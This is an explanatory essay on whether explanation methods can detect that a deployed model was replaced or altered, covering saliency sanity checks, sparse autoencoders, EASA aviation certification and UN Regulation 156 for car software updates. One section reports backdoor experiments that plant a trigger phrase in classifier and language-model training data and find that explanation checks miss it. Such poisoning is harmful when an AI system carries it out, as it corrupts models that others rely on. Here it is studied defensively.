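With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks of the network were randomized. The ranking of the pixels had lost almost all correlation with the original, but only when the comparison counted whether each pixel's value was positive or negative.

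In another test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

If f and f′ have different weights but E(f, x) and E(f′, x) are the same, the explanation cannot show that someone has replaced f with f′. A hospital might compare stored guided backpropagation maps from an approved network with maps from the network in use, and the maps could match even if every weight had changed. In the alarm example, the gradient would reveal a replacement because it is (0.8, 0.1) for model A and (0.1, 0.8) for model B.

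### Disagreement over the test

Later researchers questioned whether failing the test proves that a method ignores the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

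Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued that the randomisation test can favour worse explanations. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score when the test uses a common measure of image similarity, because noise resembles no other map. They also blurred the regions that each method rated most important and measured how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, reversing their order in the randomisation test.

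The other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. Randomising the bypassed layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful explanation should barely change either.

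These are good reasons not to rank methods by their scores. They matter less for deciding whether an explanation could reveal that a model has been replaced, because that requires sensitivity to the weights but not faithfulness. For example, a hash of the weights changes completely when one weight changes, though it doesn't explain the model at all. The examiner still needs to run the test on her own model and task, and to repeat it with the same weights to rule out random noise.

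Researchers still sometimes infer too much when an explanation passes a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed after randomisation and takes this as a sign that they show what the model uses, but maps of pure noise would also have changed.

### Random language models

A common tool for explaining language models is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity by combining only a few patterns at a time, called features, from a large dictionary. Another language model describes the text that activates each feature, and the description scores well if it helps predict where the feature is active.

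In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained model, though the gap was wider for the smallest. A control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared scored near chance, so some of the score probably comes from regularities in the text that survive random processing.

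In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained model they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Because of this difference, Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is poor evidence of learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead made parts of the autoencoder random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used features to edit the model's knowledge, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features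 while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

The problem also affects methods other than autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses. The paper reports a similar result from a randomly initialised language model, whose internal values appeared to encode whether film reviews were positive. It proposes running every analysis on randomised copies of the model as well, and reporting only findings that exceed the results from those copies.

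Telling a trained network from one with random weights is an easy test, though. Someone who replaces a deployed model will normally install another trained one, such as an earlier release or a compressed copy, and a method that passes the easy test may not be able to tell the two apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Two analysts who report different mechanisms may therefore have examined the same model.

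Retraining alone can also change explanations. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a text classifier that differed only in their random seed. They kept copies with equivalent accuracy and generated explanations for texts that all of these copies labelled the same way. When the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the explanations were almost identical across copies. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the average correlation between explanations for that class fell to about 0.7. A changed explanation can therefore result from retraining rather than a fault.

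### Two models with identical test results

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* makes the strongest case for using explanations as a check. Its theorem concerns tests based on predictions, such as accuracy, calibration (whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and coverage (for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, how often the set includes the right one).

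For any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, the theorem states that there are two models, f and f′, a set of test conditions and a set of deployment conditions such that:

- every measure calculated from the test inputs, their correct labels and the models' outputs is the same for f and f′;
- explanation fidelity is 1 for f and at most 1 − β for f′;
- f′ is less accurate than f in deployment by at least γ.

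In the proof, f′ has a feature that is always zero during testing. In the alarm example, let f compute 0.8a + 0.1b and f′ compute 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.8c, where c is a third reading that stays at 0 in every test. The models produce identical outputs in testing, but if c becomes 1 in use, f′ sounds the alarm whatever a and b are. A list of the weights shows the difference.

The paper measures such differences by comparing φ, a list of how strongly each feature influences the model, with a reference list φ₀ from the approved version:

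S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional, so S is 0 for an unchanged model. The paper sets the limit at 0.20. S is 0.29 for f′ in the example and 0.75 for model B compared with model A, so both would fail. But if the weight on c were 0.6, S would be 0.198 and f′ would pass, although c alone could still trigger the alarm. Halving both of model A's weights leaves S at 0, yet the resulting model never sounds the alarm. An ordinary accuracy test would catch that error, which supports the paper's recommendation to require both kinds of check.

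The theorem shows that such pairs exist but does not show that they are common. It also assumes that the examiner sees only the model's behaviour on inputs like those in the test set. An examiner with access to the weights could find the hidden weight, but she would also discover it from the output alone if she set c to 1 herself. The examiner also needs a trustworthy φ₀, which must come from a model whose identity someone has already established.

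### Experiments with hidden triggers

The first experiment used two simple classifiers as the theorem's pair. In testing, both had an accuracy of 82.4 per cent and coverage of 88.2 per cent. Fidelity was 1.00 for one and 0.19 for the other, whose accuracy fell to 40.9 per cent when the hidden feature became active.

A more realistic experiment used 30,066 messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine. A linear classifier predicted which messages people would forward most. The attacker added a rare phrase to some of the widely forwarded training messages, then appended it to other messages once the classifier was in use. The attack succeeded when the classifier rated such a message as likely to spread.

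| Share of widely forwarded training messages with the phrase | Accuracy | Coverage | S | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 89.9% | 0.098 | 27.9% |
| 15% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.105 | 66.1% |
| 35% | 78.5% | 89.6% | 0.120 | 76.8% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 89.9% | 0.177 | 88.4% |

As the attack got stronger, coverage stayed flat, accuracy improved and S rose. The paper concludes that S was the only one of its measures to track the attack. S did rise with the attack, but it never reached the limit of 0.20, so the check would have passed every poisoned model in the table. An unpoisoned model trained on only 1,200 messages had an S of 0.238 and would have failed. The full list of influences was more informative than S, because half of the twenty largest increases were for fragments of the planted phrase.

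The check did worse on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the attacker planted a trigger in 20 per cent of one class, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Coverage on clean text did not reveal the attack, and neither did the explanations, because the examiners computed them on texts without the trigger. S was also at or above 0.20 for unpoisoned models. The paper reports this as a limit of its method.

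### Proofs and testable claims

Some explanations come with a mathematical proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes an algorithm that looks for a set of features that is enough to fix the decision. As long as those features keep their values, the network f assigns the same class to input x however the others vary within a distance ε. The algorithm takes the features one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the class could change if that feature were also allowed to vary.

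In a small network trained on breast cancer data, the algorithm proved that five of nine features could vary together without changing the class. It found counterexamples for three others, and the verifier ran out of time on the ninth. De Palma and colleagues also obtained useful results for a digit recogniser with about 230,000 activation units, though unresolved features are common at that size.

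The guarantee covers only the stated f, x and ε, and it holds on the device only if the verifier is practically sound. For example, when a = b = 1, the reading a is by itself a verified explanation of model A's alarm, since 0.8 exceeds the threshold whatever b is. The same statement is false for model B, whose alarm stops if b drops to 0.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a criterion for whether a whole model is explainable. An explanation must include a hypothesis about each part of the model and about how the parts combine. Each hypothesis needs evidence that the audience accepts, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the part. A model is explainable if such an explanation exists, and explained once someone has produced it. By this standard, a feature attribution is evidence at most, because it includes no hypothesis about how the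 model uses the feature. Merry and colleagues report a complete explanation of PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model that doctors in New Zealand use.

Claims of this kind are easy to recheck after an update. One example is a component that computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with the hypothesis that risk is lowest at age 50. If an update made β₁ negative, risk would peak at 50 and the recheck would fail. But the hypothesis holds for every positive β₁, so an updated model could pass and still give patients very different risk scores than it did before.

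### When an explanation can serve as a check

An examiner can use explanations to detect a changed artefact if she has a reference explanation from the approved model and computes the new one on the artefact in use, with the same method, inputs and settings. The inputs must activate whatever has changed, and she must know how much explanations vary between acceptable versions. A large mismatch is then good evidence of a change, but a match is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, as the alarm with a weight of 0.6 on c shows.

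If she has the file, comparing its hash with the approved file's is a better test of identity. The comparison needs no threshold, and if the approved file was clean, it would expose even a trigger that no test input activates.

Explanations are more useful when the hash is supposed to change, as it does after retraining or compression. Deleting the smallest 70 per cent of the Telegram classifier's weights left coverage at 88 per cent, within the researchers' limit, but raised S to 0.26. A hash would have shown only that the file had changed, while the explanation showed that the classifier now relied on its features in different proportions, which an engineer would want to investigate before release.

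For closed services, whose customers cannot inspect the weights, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* recommends auditing on the provider's side, depositing the weights with a third party, or using attested execution.

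## Aviation: visual traffic detection and the European rules

A company that builds aircraft equipment owns the model, the training data and the hardware, so it has access that customers of a closed service lack. But it usually trains the model on one kind of computer and runs it on another in the aircraft. The installed file is a converted version, so its hash can't match that of the trained model. The company has to show in some other way that its findings about the trained model apply to the converted one.

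*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) works through this problem for a camera system that detects other aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops the EU's common aviation safety rules, ran the project from July 2020 to May 2021 with Daedalean, the Swiss company that makes the detector. The 2024 edition includes an appendix on graphics chips. Daedalean has a commercial interest in getting such systems certified, and EASA's part in the project doesn't commit it to approving this detector.

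### A camera that looks for other aircraft

Existing collision-avoidance equipment detects only aircraft that carry compatible devices. Daedalean's detector supplements it by also finding aircraft without them. A 12-megapixel camera in the nose takes pictures at a fixed rate, and ordinary software cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network draws boxes around possible aircraft in each tile and gives each box a category and a confidence value. Ordinary tracking software joins the boxes from successive pictures into tracks and estimates the time to a collision. The team limits machine learning to single pictures because engineers can analyse the rest of the system with established methods.

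The detector has to work only in stated conditions, which include good weather, daylight from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, and a height of at least 300 feet above the ground. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. Every statistical claim about the detector applies to pictures from this domain.

Cima and colleagues consider two uses for the detector, advising a pilot and providing input to a fully autonomous flight computer. They rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

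| Failure | Advising a pilot | Autonomous flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detector stops working and reports it, with no aircraft on a collision course | minor | minor |
| Detector stops working unnoticed, with no aircraft on a collision course | major | hazardous |
| Detector stops working unnoticed, with an aircraft on a collision course | hazardous | catastrophic |
| Display shows the wrong picture of a detected aircraft | minor | no display |

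### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, working down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to individual pieces of hardware and software, then back up through tests at each level. This isn't enough for a neural network, because much of its behaviour comes from data, and no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "detect helicopters". EASA and Daedalean's first joint project, in 2020, therefore added a second V for data and training. The resulting W-shaped process has nine steps for the traffic detector.

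1. **Requirements.** Engineers specify what the detector must find and in which conditions.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label pictures that cover those conditions, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the candidate networks, the error measures and the training computers.
4. **Model training.** They train the candidates and use the validation set to pick the best.
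5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate that model on the test set and study its failures.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model for the aircraft's hardware.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They test the converted model on that hardware for accuracy, speed and memory use.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly throughout.
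9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against the original requirements.

EASA and Daedalean use the term "learning assurance" for the evidence from the data and training steps. This evidence supports the claim that the model will perform as required on new pictures, and it adds to the usual assurance for hardware and software. The process assumes that the network stops learning before it is used in flight.

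In March 2021, the French-Canadian research project DEEL published a white paper on the same topics, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Cima and colleagues describe its findings as compatible with those of the first joint project.

### What can change during conversion

Training a network requires processing huge amounts of data and calculating gradients, but without a strict time limit. The aircraft's computer only has to run the finished network, but it must do so within a fixed time and at temperatures as low as −20°C. The team roughly estimates that a detector handling six 12-megapixel pictures a second can have about 100 million parameters and need ten trillion operations a second. General-purpose processors with certification evidence aren't fast enough.

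Graphics chips are fast enough, but Daedalean prefers chips whose circuits it can configure. Makers of graphics chips rarely disclose known faults. One AMD series depends on about 650 KB of secret microcode, and two chips sold as the same product can have different regions disabled, which affects their timing. The software for these chips may also test many versions of an operation and keep the fastest. That can change the order of additions, which matters for the rounding problems described earlier. Configurable chips give Daedalean more control, but it has to verify its own circuits and the compiler that targets them.

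The conversion can change the model. Engineers usually pass it through a common file format, and the programs that write and read the file may handle image edges or interpret default settings differently. Engineers also remove functions used only in training. To make the network faster, they may quantise it or prune it by deleting weights that seem to contribute little.

Quantisation shows how the operational design domain can affect the conversion. To store values between α and β in n bits, engineers use steps of size

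s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1)

and round each value to the nearest step. For values between −1 and 1, eight bits give steps of 0.008 and four bits give steps of 0.133. The software clips anything outside the range. In one common method, engineers run sample pictures through the network and set α and β from the values that occur inside it. If the sample contains no bright sunlight, and sunlight later produces values above β, the network will lose information that the trained version had. The training data may have covered sunlight perfectly well.

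Cima and colleagues write Tf for the model that results from applying conversion T to model f, so Tf is the g of the first section. They list several conditions that engineers might try to prove about the two:

- Tf and f give the same output for every input.
- Their outputs differ by less than a small amount ε for every input.
- Their outputs are the same, or differ by less than ε, on average over the operational design domain.

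They say that every property of f carries over to Tf under the first condition. This is true of accuracy and of explanations that depend only on outputs, such as LIME's, but not of explanations by internal mechanism, which need more than matching outputs. They also expect even the weaker conditions to be hard to prove after a complete change of hardware and software.

### Measuring the error again

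Their solution is to test the converted model directly. For N labelled pictures x₁, ..., x_N with correct answers y₁, ..., y_N, the in-sample error is

E_in(f) = (1/N) Σ m(f(x_i), y_i)

where m is a penalty, such as 1 for a missed aircraft and 0 for a detected one. Statistical theory limits how much worse a model can do on new pictures than on these. The limit depends on the measured error, the data and the class of models that the engineers considered, but usually not on how they arrived at the final weights. So they can measure E_in(Tf) on the aircraft's hardware and apply the theory to that. Comparing it with E_in(f) then serves as a sanity check, since a large difference would point to a fault in the conversion.

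Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, a development tool needs formal qualification if it replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output. Testing Tf on the target hardware verifies much of the output of both the training software and the converter, which may ease the requirements on them. It may greatly reduce what engineers have to prove about the training software, which can be very large. TensorFlow, a popular training framework, contained more than 9,500 C++ files in April 2021.

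The team warns that aircraft hardware isn't built for running large test sets. At six pictures a second, a million pictures would take about 46 hours, which seems acceptable for a final release but slow for comparing many candidates. The theory applies to a mathematical function, so Daedalean still needs evidence that the hardware computes the function the file describes, apart from rounding errors it can bound.

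A matching average error is weak evidence that the two models make the same decisions. Suppose engineers test both on 10,000 pictures that each contain an aircraft, and each model misses 200. E_in is 2 per cent for both, but if the models miss entirely different aircraft, they disagree on 400 pictures. An engineer who used f to explain why the detector had missed a helicopter might find that f detects it. She can measure this risk without new data by counting the pictures on which f and Tf disagree.

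### What the theory says about a large network

As an example of such a limit, Cima and colleagues give the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound. If the N pictures are independent random samples from the operational design domain, then with probability greater than 1 − δ, the error on new pictures exceeds the measured error by at most

√((d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can fit no matter how each example is labeled yes or no. A class with a large d can fit even random labels, so a low error on a small dataset is poor evidence that the model has learned anything general.

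With d = 1,000, N = 1,000,000 pictures and δ = 0.01, d log(2N/d) is about 7,601 and log(1/δ) is about 4.6. Their sum divided by N is about 0.0076, and the square root of that is about 0.087. A detector that missed 2 per cent of aircraft in the data could therefore miss up to 10.7 per cent of new ones.

That guarantee is already loose, and for networks of realistic size the formula gives none. For a common type of network with W weights and L layers, the best general estimate of d grows in proportion to W × L × log W. Even if d were only equal to the number of weights, 100 million in the team's estimate, 2N/d would be 0.02. Its logarithm is negative, so the formula gives no usable number. Returning to 0.087 would take 100 billion pictures, or more than 500 years of recording at six a second.

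Testing on held-out data avoids the problem. If the engineers fix a single model before anyone evaluates it on the test set, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to

√(log(1/δ) / (2N))

The formula doesn't contain d, so the gap doesn't depend on the size of the network. With a million pictures and δ = 0.01, the gap is 0.0015. The engineers should measure the error of Tf on the test set, because for a large network a low error on the training pictures guarantees almost nothing about the error on new ones. They also can't keep adjusting the conversion until the test result looks good, because the model would then depend on the test set.

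Both formulas assume independent samples, but successive video pictures are nearly identical. A million pictures at six a second cover only 46 hours of flight. If just one picture a minute counts as a new sample, N falls to about 2,800 and the gap rises to 0.029. Similarly, Cima and colleagues point out that a network that has seen few training pictures of some situation is likely to fail on several pictures in a row, which the tracking software can't correct as easily as a single miss.

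An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the sun is close to the camera's line of sight in 1 per cent of the pictures, and the network misses 80 per cent of the aircraft in them. These misses add less than one percentage point to the overall miss rate. The team therefore wants engineers to measure errors separately in different parts of the domain.

During flight, a monitor has to check that the pictures still come from the domain. It can compare altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast with the expected ranges, or use a learned model to spot unusual pictures. Brightening a dark picture doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't restore the detail that the darkness hid. The team also argues that a monitor can't make up for a poor network, because recognising a dangerous situation may be as hard as detecting the traffic, and reporting failures doesn't make the detector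 work.

For a network of this size, the VC bound contributes very little to the safety argument, which depends on well-chosen data, tests on held-out data using the aircraft's hardware, separate results for difficult conditions, and the monitor.

### Who needs an explanation

In 2021, EASA provisionally defined explainability as the ability to give people understandable and relevant information on "how an AI/ML application is coming to its results". Cima and colleagues classify explanations by whether they concern the whole system or a single output, which of four kinds of recipient they are for, and how much time and expertise the recipient has. The last column of the table follows from the difference between f and Tf and is not part of their classification.

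| Recipient | Purpose | Model that the explanation must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | find faults in the data or the network | trained model, with a recheck after conversion |
| Regulator | examine the case for approval | converted model |
| Pilot | decide how far to trust an alert | model running in the aircraft |
| Accident investigator | find out why the detector failed | exact version used on that flight |

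Many explanation methods can't easily produce what the last three need. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation require gradients, but the aircraft's hardware normally can't calculate them, and the conversion removes the functions that do. Engineers can therefore usually apply these methods only to f, or to a copy of Tf on another machine.

An occlusion map needs only the network's outputs. The software covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the detection probability falls. Covering a tile with patches of 32 by 32 pixels takes 256 runs of the network. Hardware that processes six full pictures a second can run the network on more than 300 tiles a second, so it could produce an occlusion map of one tile in about a second.

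### The traffic cone

One of Daedalean's networks mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part with a similar triangular shape. In an error rate, the cone would count as one false alarm, or not at all if the test pictures contained no cones. The explanation suggests that other objects of that shape could also trigger false alarms, and engineers can use it to decide which training pictures to add.

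The resemblance is still only a plausible guess at the cause of the error. Cima and colleagues say that showing which pictures produce similar activity inside the network could have helped explain it. A more direct test would be to edit the triangular part out of the helicopter pictures and see whether the network's confidence falls. The cone poses little danger in flight, because the system suppresses detections below 300 feet. But if that suppression fails, false alarms from ground objects could distract the crew during take-off or landing, and the team rates this failure as major.

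The team warns that using explanation methods without a clear purpose can create "an incorrect sense of additional confidence". People tend to notice the pictures that confirm what they already believe, and papers often show the most convincing examples. The team therefore wants engineers to set requirements before choosing a method. For example, a saliency map should pass the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, and it shouldn't use the correct answer.

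Another suggested requirement is that the map should be brightest around the aircraft and dark elsewhere. This could rule out faithful maps. The team describes a classifier meant to distinguish dogs from wolves that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the snow and fail the requirement. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, could pass on a picture of a helicopter against a clear sky. The requirement is therefore a poor way to choose the method for producing maps, but it makes sense as a test of the network once engineers have other evidence that the map is faithful.

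Missed aircraft are often more dangerous than false alarms, and harder to explain because there is no bounding box to analyse. The team suggests showing where the network's confidence came closest to the detection threshold, and finding other images that produce similar activity inside the network.

A pilot gets a much simpler explanation, an enlarged picture of the detected object, which Cima and colleagues call a clear proof of a correct detection. If the pilot can see a helicopter in the picture, the detection is right, however the network made it. The picture doesn't show how the network works, so it remains useful even if the aircraft runs a different version from the one that engineers examined.

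However, the safety assessment gives the picture very little weight. The team rates losing the picture, or even showing a misleading one, as minor because it assumes that the crew can decide how to avoid traffic without the picture. The picture also can't warn the pilot about an aircraft that the network missed. Nobody is there to look at the picture in the autonomous version, where an unnoticed failure can be catastrophic.

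The display can also show confidence values and mark positions that the tracker has extrapolated. A modern network's confidence values often don't match how often it is right, and conversion can change them, so engineers should check them on Tf as well.

### A statistical guarantee as an explanation

Cima and colleagues make the bolder claim that their approach gives "stronger global explanations than those available for complex human decisions". A network's weights explain its outputs completely, but nobody can understand millions of them, so the team offers the data, the W-shaped process and the statistical argument as a system-level explanation. A pilot could review the data and a machine-learning specialist could follow the mathematics. By comparison, they argue, nobody can describe in general how a pilot's brain turns what she sees into a decision.

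The claim has some merit. A table of error rates for haze, low sun and distant aircraft describes how the detector behaves in general and helps a regulator predict when it will fail. Engineers can also measure those rates on the aircraft's own hardware, so the rates describe Tf directly, unlike a saliency map computed on a workstation.

But error rates don't explain why the network produces a given output. If the two readings in the alarm example were always equal in use, models A and B would have the same statistical guarantee, although they rely on different sensors. Nor could an investigator use the guarantee to find out what caused a particular miss. The comparison with pilots has the same weakness. Passing a flying test is good evidence of a pilot's competence, but few people would say it explains her decisions.

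The process the team describes is better called assurance, meaning justified confidence that the detector is acceptable for its use. The team also accepts that the statistical argument is not enough on its own, because it assumes that the data represent the operational design domain. If all the training pictures of helicopters show one type, a test set with the same gap will give a reassuring error rate. An explanation that traces a false alarm to the shape of that type exposes the gap. Engineers can use explanations in this way to test an assumption behind the guarantee, working with the trained model before they convert it. If they find a gap, they have to correct the data, retrain the network and repeat the conversion and the tests.

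### The European rules so far

EASA has developed its guidance for machine learning in a series of concept papers, and it used the two Daedalean projects in preparing the first. It sorts applications by the role left to people:

- **Level 1:** the system assists a person.
- **Level 2:** the system and a person work together, and the system may act automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** the system operates with little or no human intervention.

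The traffic detector would fall under Level 1 when it advises a pilot and under Level 3 as part of a fully autonomous aircraft.

| Date | Document | Content and status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 2 | guidance for Levels 1 and 2, limited to machine learning |
| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
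| June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI; comments closed on 12 August |

Issue 2 sets objectives for companies seeking approval, but EASA states that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still apply it to a particular product through a document written for that certification project. A company can therefore use Issue 2 to learn what EASA is likely to expect, but it has no assurance that meeting the objectives will be enough for approval.

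NPA 2025-07, a step towards formal rules, is EASA's response to the EU's AI Act, which applies to aviation mainly through the sector's own legislation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work, but not the second.

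Proposed Issue 3, which EASA (2026) describes as the last concept paper in its current programme, covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. For the autonomous traffic detector, the people who still need explanations are therefore designers, regulators and investigators.

### How the requirements depend on one another

In Issue 2, EASA puts explanations used in development and after operations next to learning assurance, and explanations used during operations under human factors. This matches the needs of their users, since an investigator has months and needs the exact model, while a pilot has seconds and needs a picture. Information security has its own section and its own scale for adjusting requirements to risk.

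EASA's first concept paper already listed the implementation of the trained model, the verification of the inference model and configuration management under separate headings, all before explainability. These tasks connect an examined model to a running one.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA includes verification and configuration control in AI assurance. For explainability, it asks for information that helps people understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, and adds that "the level of explanation should be fit for the safety and operational context". It suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect and manage cyber threats after deployment. It presents assurance, explainability and human oversight as supporting one another.

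When an explanation is used as evidence, however, it depends on the other assurance evidence more than that evidence depends on it. If a detector misses a glider, an investigator who wants to know why must first know which network was running. Configuration management records show which version and settings were in the aircraft. Security controls give her reason to think that nobody had altered that version, and inference-model verification shows how it performed on the same type of hardware before release. Without this evidence, she could explain the network in the company's archive but wouldn't know whether it was the same one that missed the glider.

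A company can complete those three tasks without producing any saliency maps. Explanations help with the other tasks mainly by revealing mistakes in the data or the requirements, as happened with the traffic cone.

EASA's approach to software tools could also apply to explanation methods. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check. By that standard, a tool that produces saliency maps would need qualification if an engineer accepted a dataset because the maps looked right, but not if the engineer only used them to get ideas for further tests.

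Retraining remains difficult. Cima and colleagues listed changes after certification among the questions they hadn't addressed. In 2026, EASA included change management in the evidence authorities should consider, and suggested they ask how a company will notice declining performance or changes in the incoming data. After retraining the detector, the company has to repeat the conversion and the tests on the target hardware. Explanations of the old version may still help the company decide what to look for.

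American and European engineers share much of the framework. DO-178C and its European counterpart, ED-12C, are identical, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is working on a standard for machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) affects the traffic detector mainly through its guidance on hardware. A 2016 paper by its certification software team addresses multicore processors, as does later guidance from EASA. Cima and colleagues apply both to graphics chips, which divide work among thousands of small processing units in ways that their makers keep secret. That secrecy makes it hard to show either authority that the hardware will run the network predictably and on time, and an explanation of the network wouldn't resolve this difficulty.

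## Road vehicles: identified and signed software

A carmaker can send new software to cars it has already sold. If the update contains a retrained pedestrian detector, those cars stop running the model they had when an authority approved their design. The main international rule for such changes is UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect on 22 January 2021, according to *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries on several continents apply the vehicle rules that UNECE's World Forum writes. Many of them use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design and the manufacturer can then sell every car that matches it.

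In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the VCA, Britain's approval authority. It has applied since July 2022 to types whose manufacturers send updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

### What the regulation requires

The UN (2021) defines software as the "digital data and instruction" in an electronic control system. A detector's learned weights are digital data, so they count as software. A software update can also be a change to configuration parameters, such as a new detection threshold.

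The manufacturer must run a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying, protecting, checking and recording updates. An authority audits these procedures, partly through interviews, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It also tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the documented measures are in place. The audit covers how the company handles updates in general, so a certificate does not show that any outsider has examined a particular detector.

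A vehicle type can have an RXSWIN (RX software identification number), which identifies the software relevant to its approval under a UN regulation, with X standing for the regulation's number. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, a guide from a testing company, gives the example of steering software, whose number would start with "RX79" because Regulation No. 79 covers steering. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer must keep an auditable register of the relevant software versions before and after every update, with "integrity validation data" for detecting changes to the files.

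An RXSWIN alone does not identify a model, because the manufacturer has to change it only if an update leads to an extended or new type approval. If version 9 of a pedestrian detector replaces version 8 without affecting the approval, both can have the same RXSWIN, and an inspector needs the individual version numbers to tell them apart. UL recommends a different RXSWIN for every software version, which the 2021 text does not require. The World Forum has since adopted a new series of amendments that updates the RXSWIN provisions, according to *UN R156*, a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Newer approvals may therefore follow different numbering rules.

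The integrity data can also be weaker than the name suggests, because the regulation accepts checksums as well as hashes. A simple checksum catches accidental damage but, unlike a sound hash, often lets an attacker construct a different file with the same value.

### When an update affects the approval

Before releasing version 9, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it will affect any approved system. The assessment includes checking whether the existing test results still cover the modified vehicle. An engineer can often trace which functions a changed line of hand-written code affects, but she can't trace the effects of retraining in the same way because it can change every weight at once.

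Even if version 9 performs better on average, it may miss some pedestrians whom version 8 detected, as with the aircraft detector and its converted copy. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the approval tests to find out whether the car still passes.

A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also describes regulated systems as not learning on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which engineers must validate, verify and assess again before delivering it under Regulation No. 156.

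In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a different approach to a UN working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, development, testing, change control and monitoring, and would not need new approval for model updates. Fixes for dangerous weaknesses could then reach cars sooner. But the authority would rely on the manufacturer's procedures to establish that an updated model is acceptable, and any explanation it had on file for the previous version would describe a model the cars no longer use.

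### One update, from the hash to the record

Suppose the manufacturer has tested version 9 and converted it for the car's chip. The manufacturer first hashes the converted weights, the preprocessing code and the configuration file. The hashes don't measure how well the detector works, and they can detect changes only in the files they cover. If the manufacturer left out the configuration file, someone could raise the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and every hash would still match.

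The manufacturer then signs the list of hashes with its secret key. A valid signature shows only that the list was signed with that key, which a thief could also have used. It doesn't show that the detector is safe, or even that the right person signed the right version. Regulation No. 156 requires protection of an update's authenticity and integrity "to reasonably prevent" compromise, but leaves the method, including any signature scheme, to the manufacturer.

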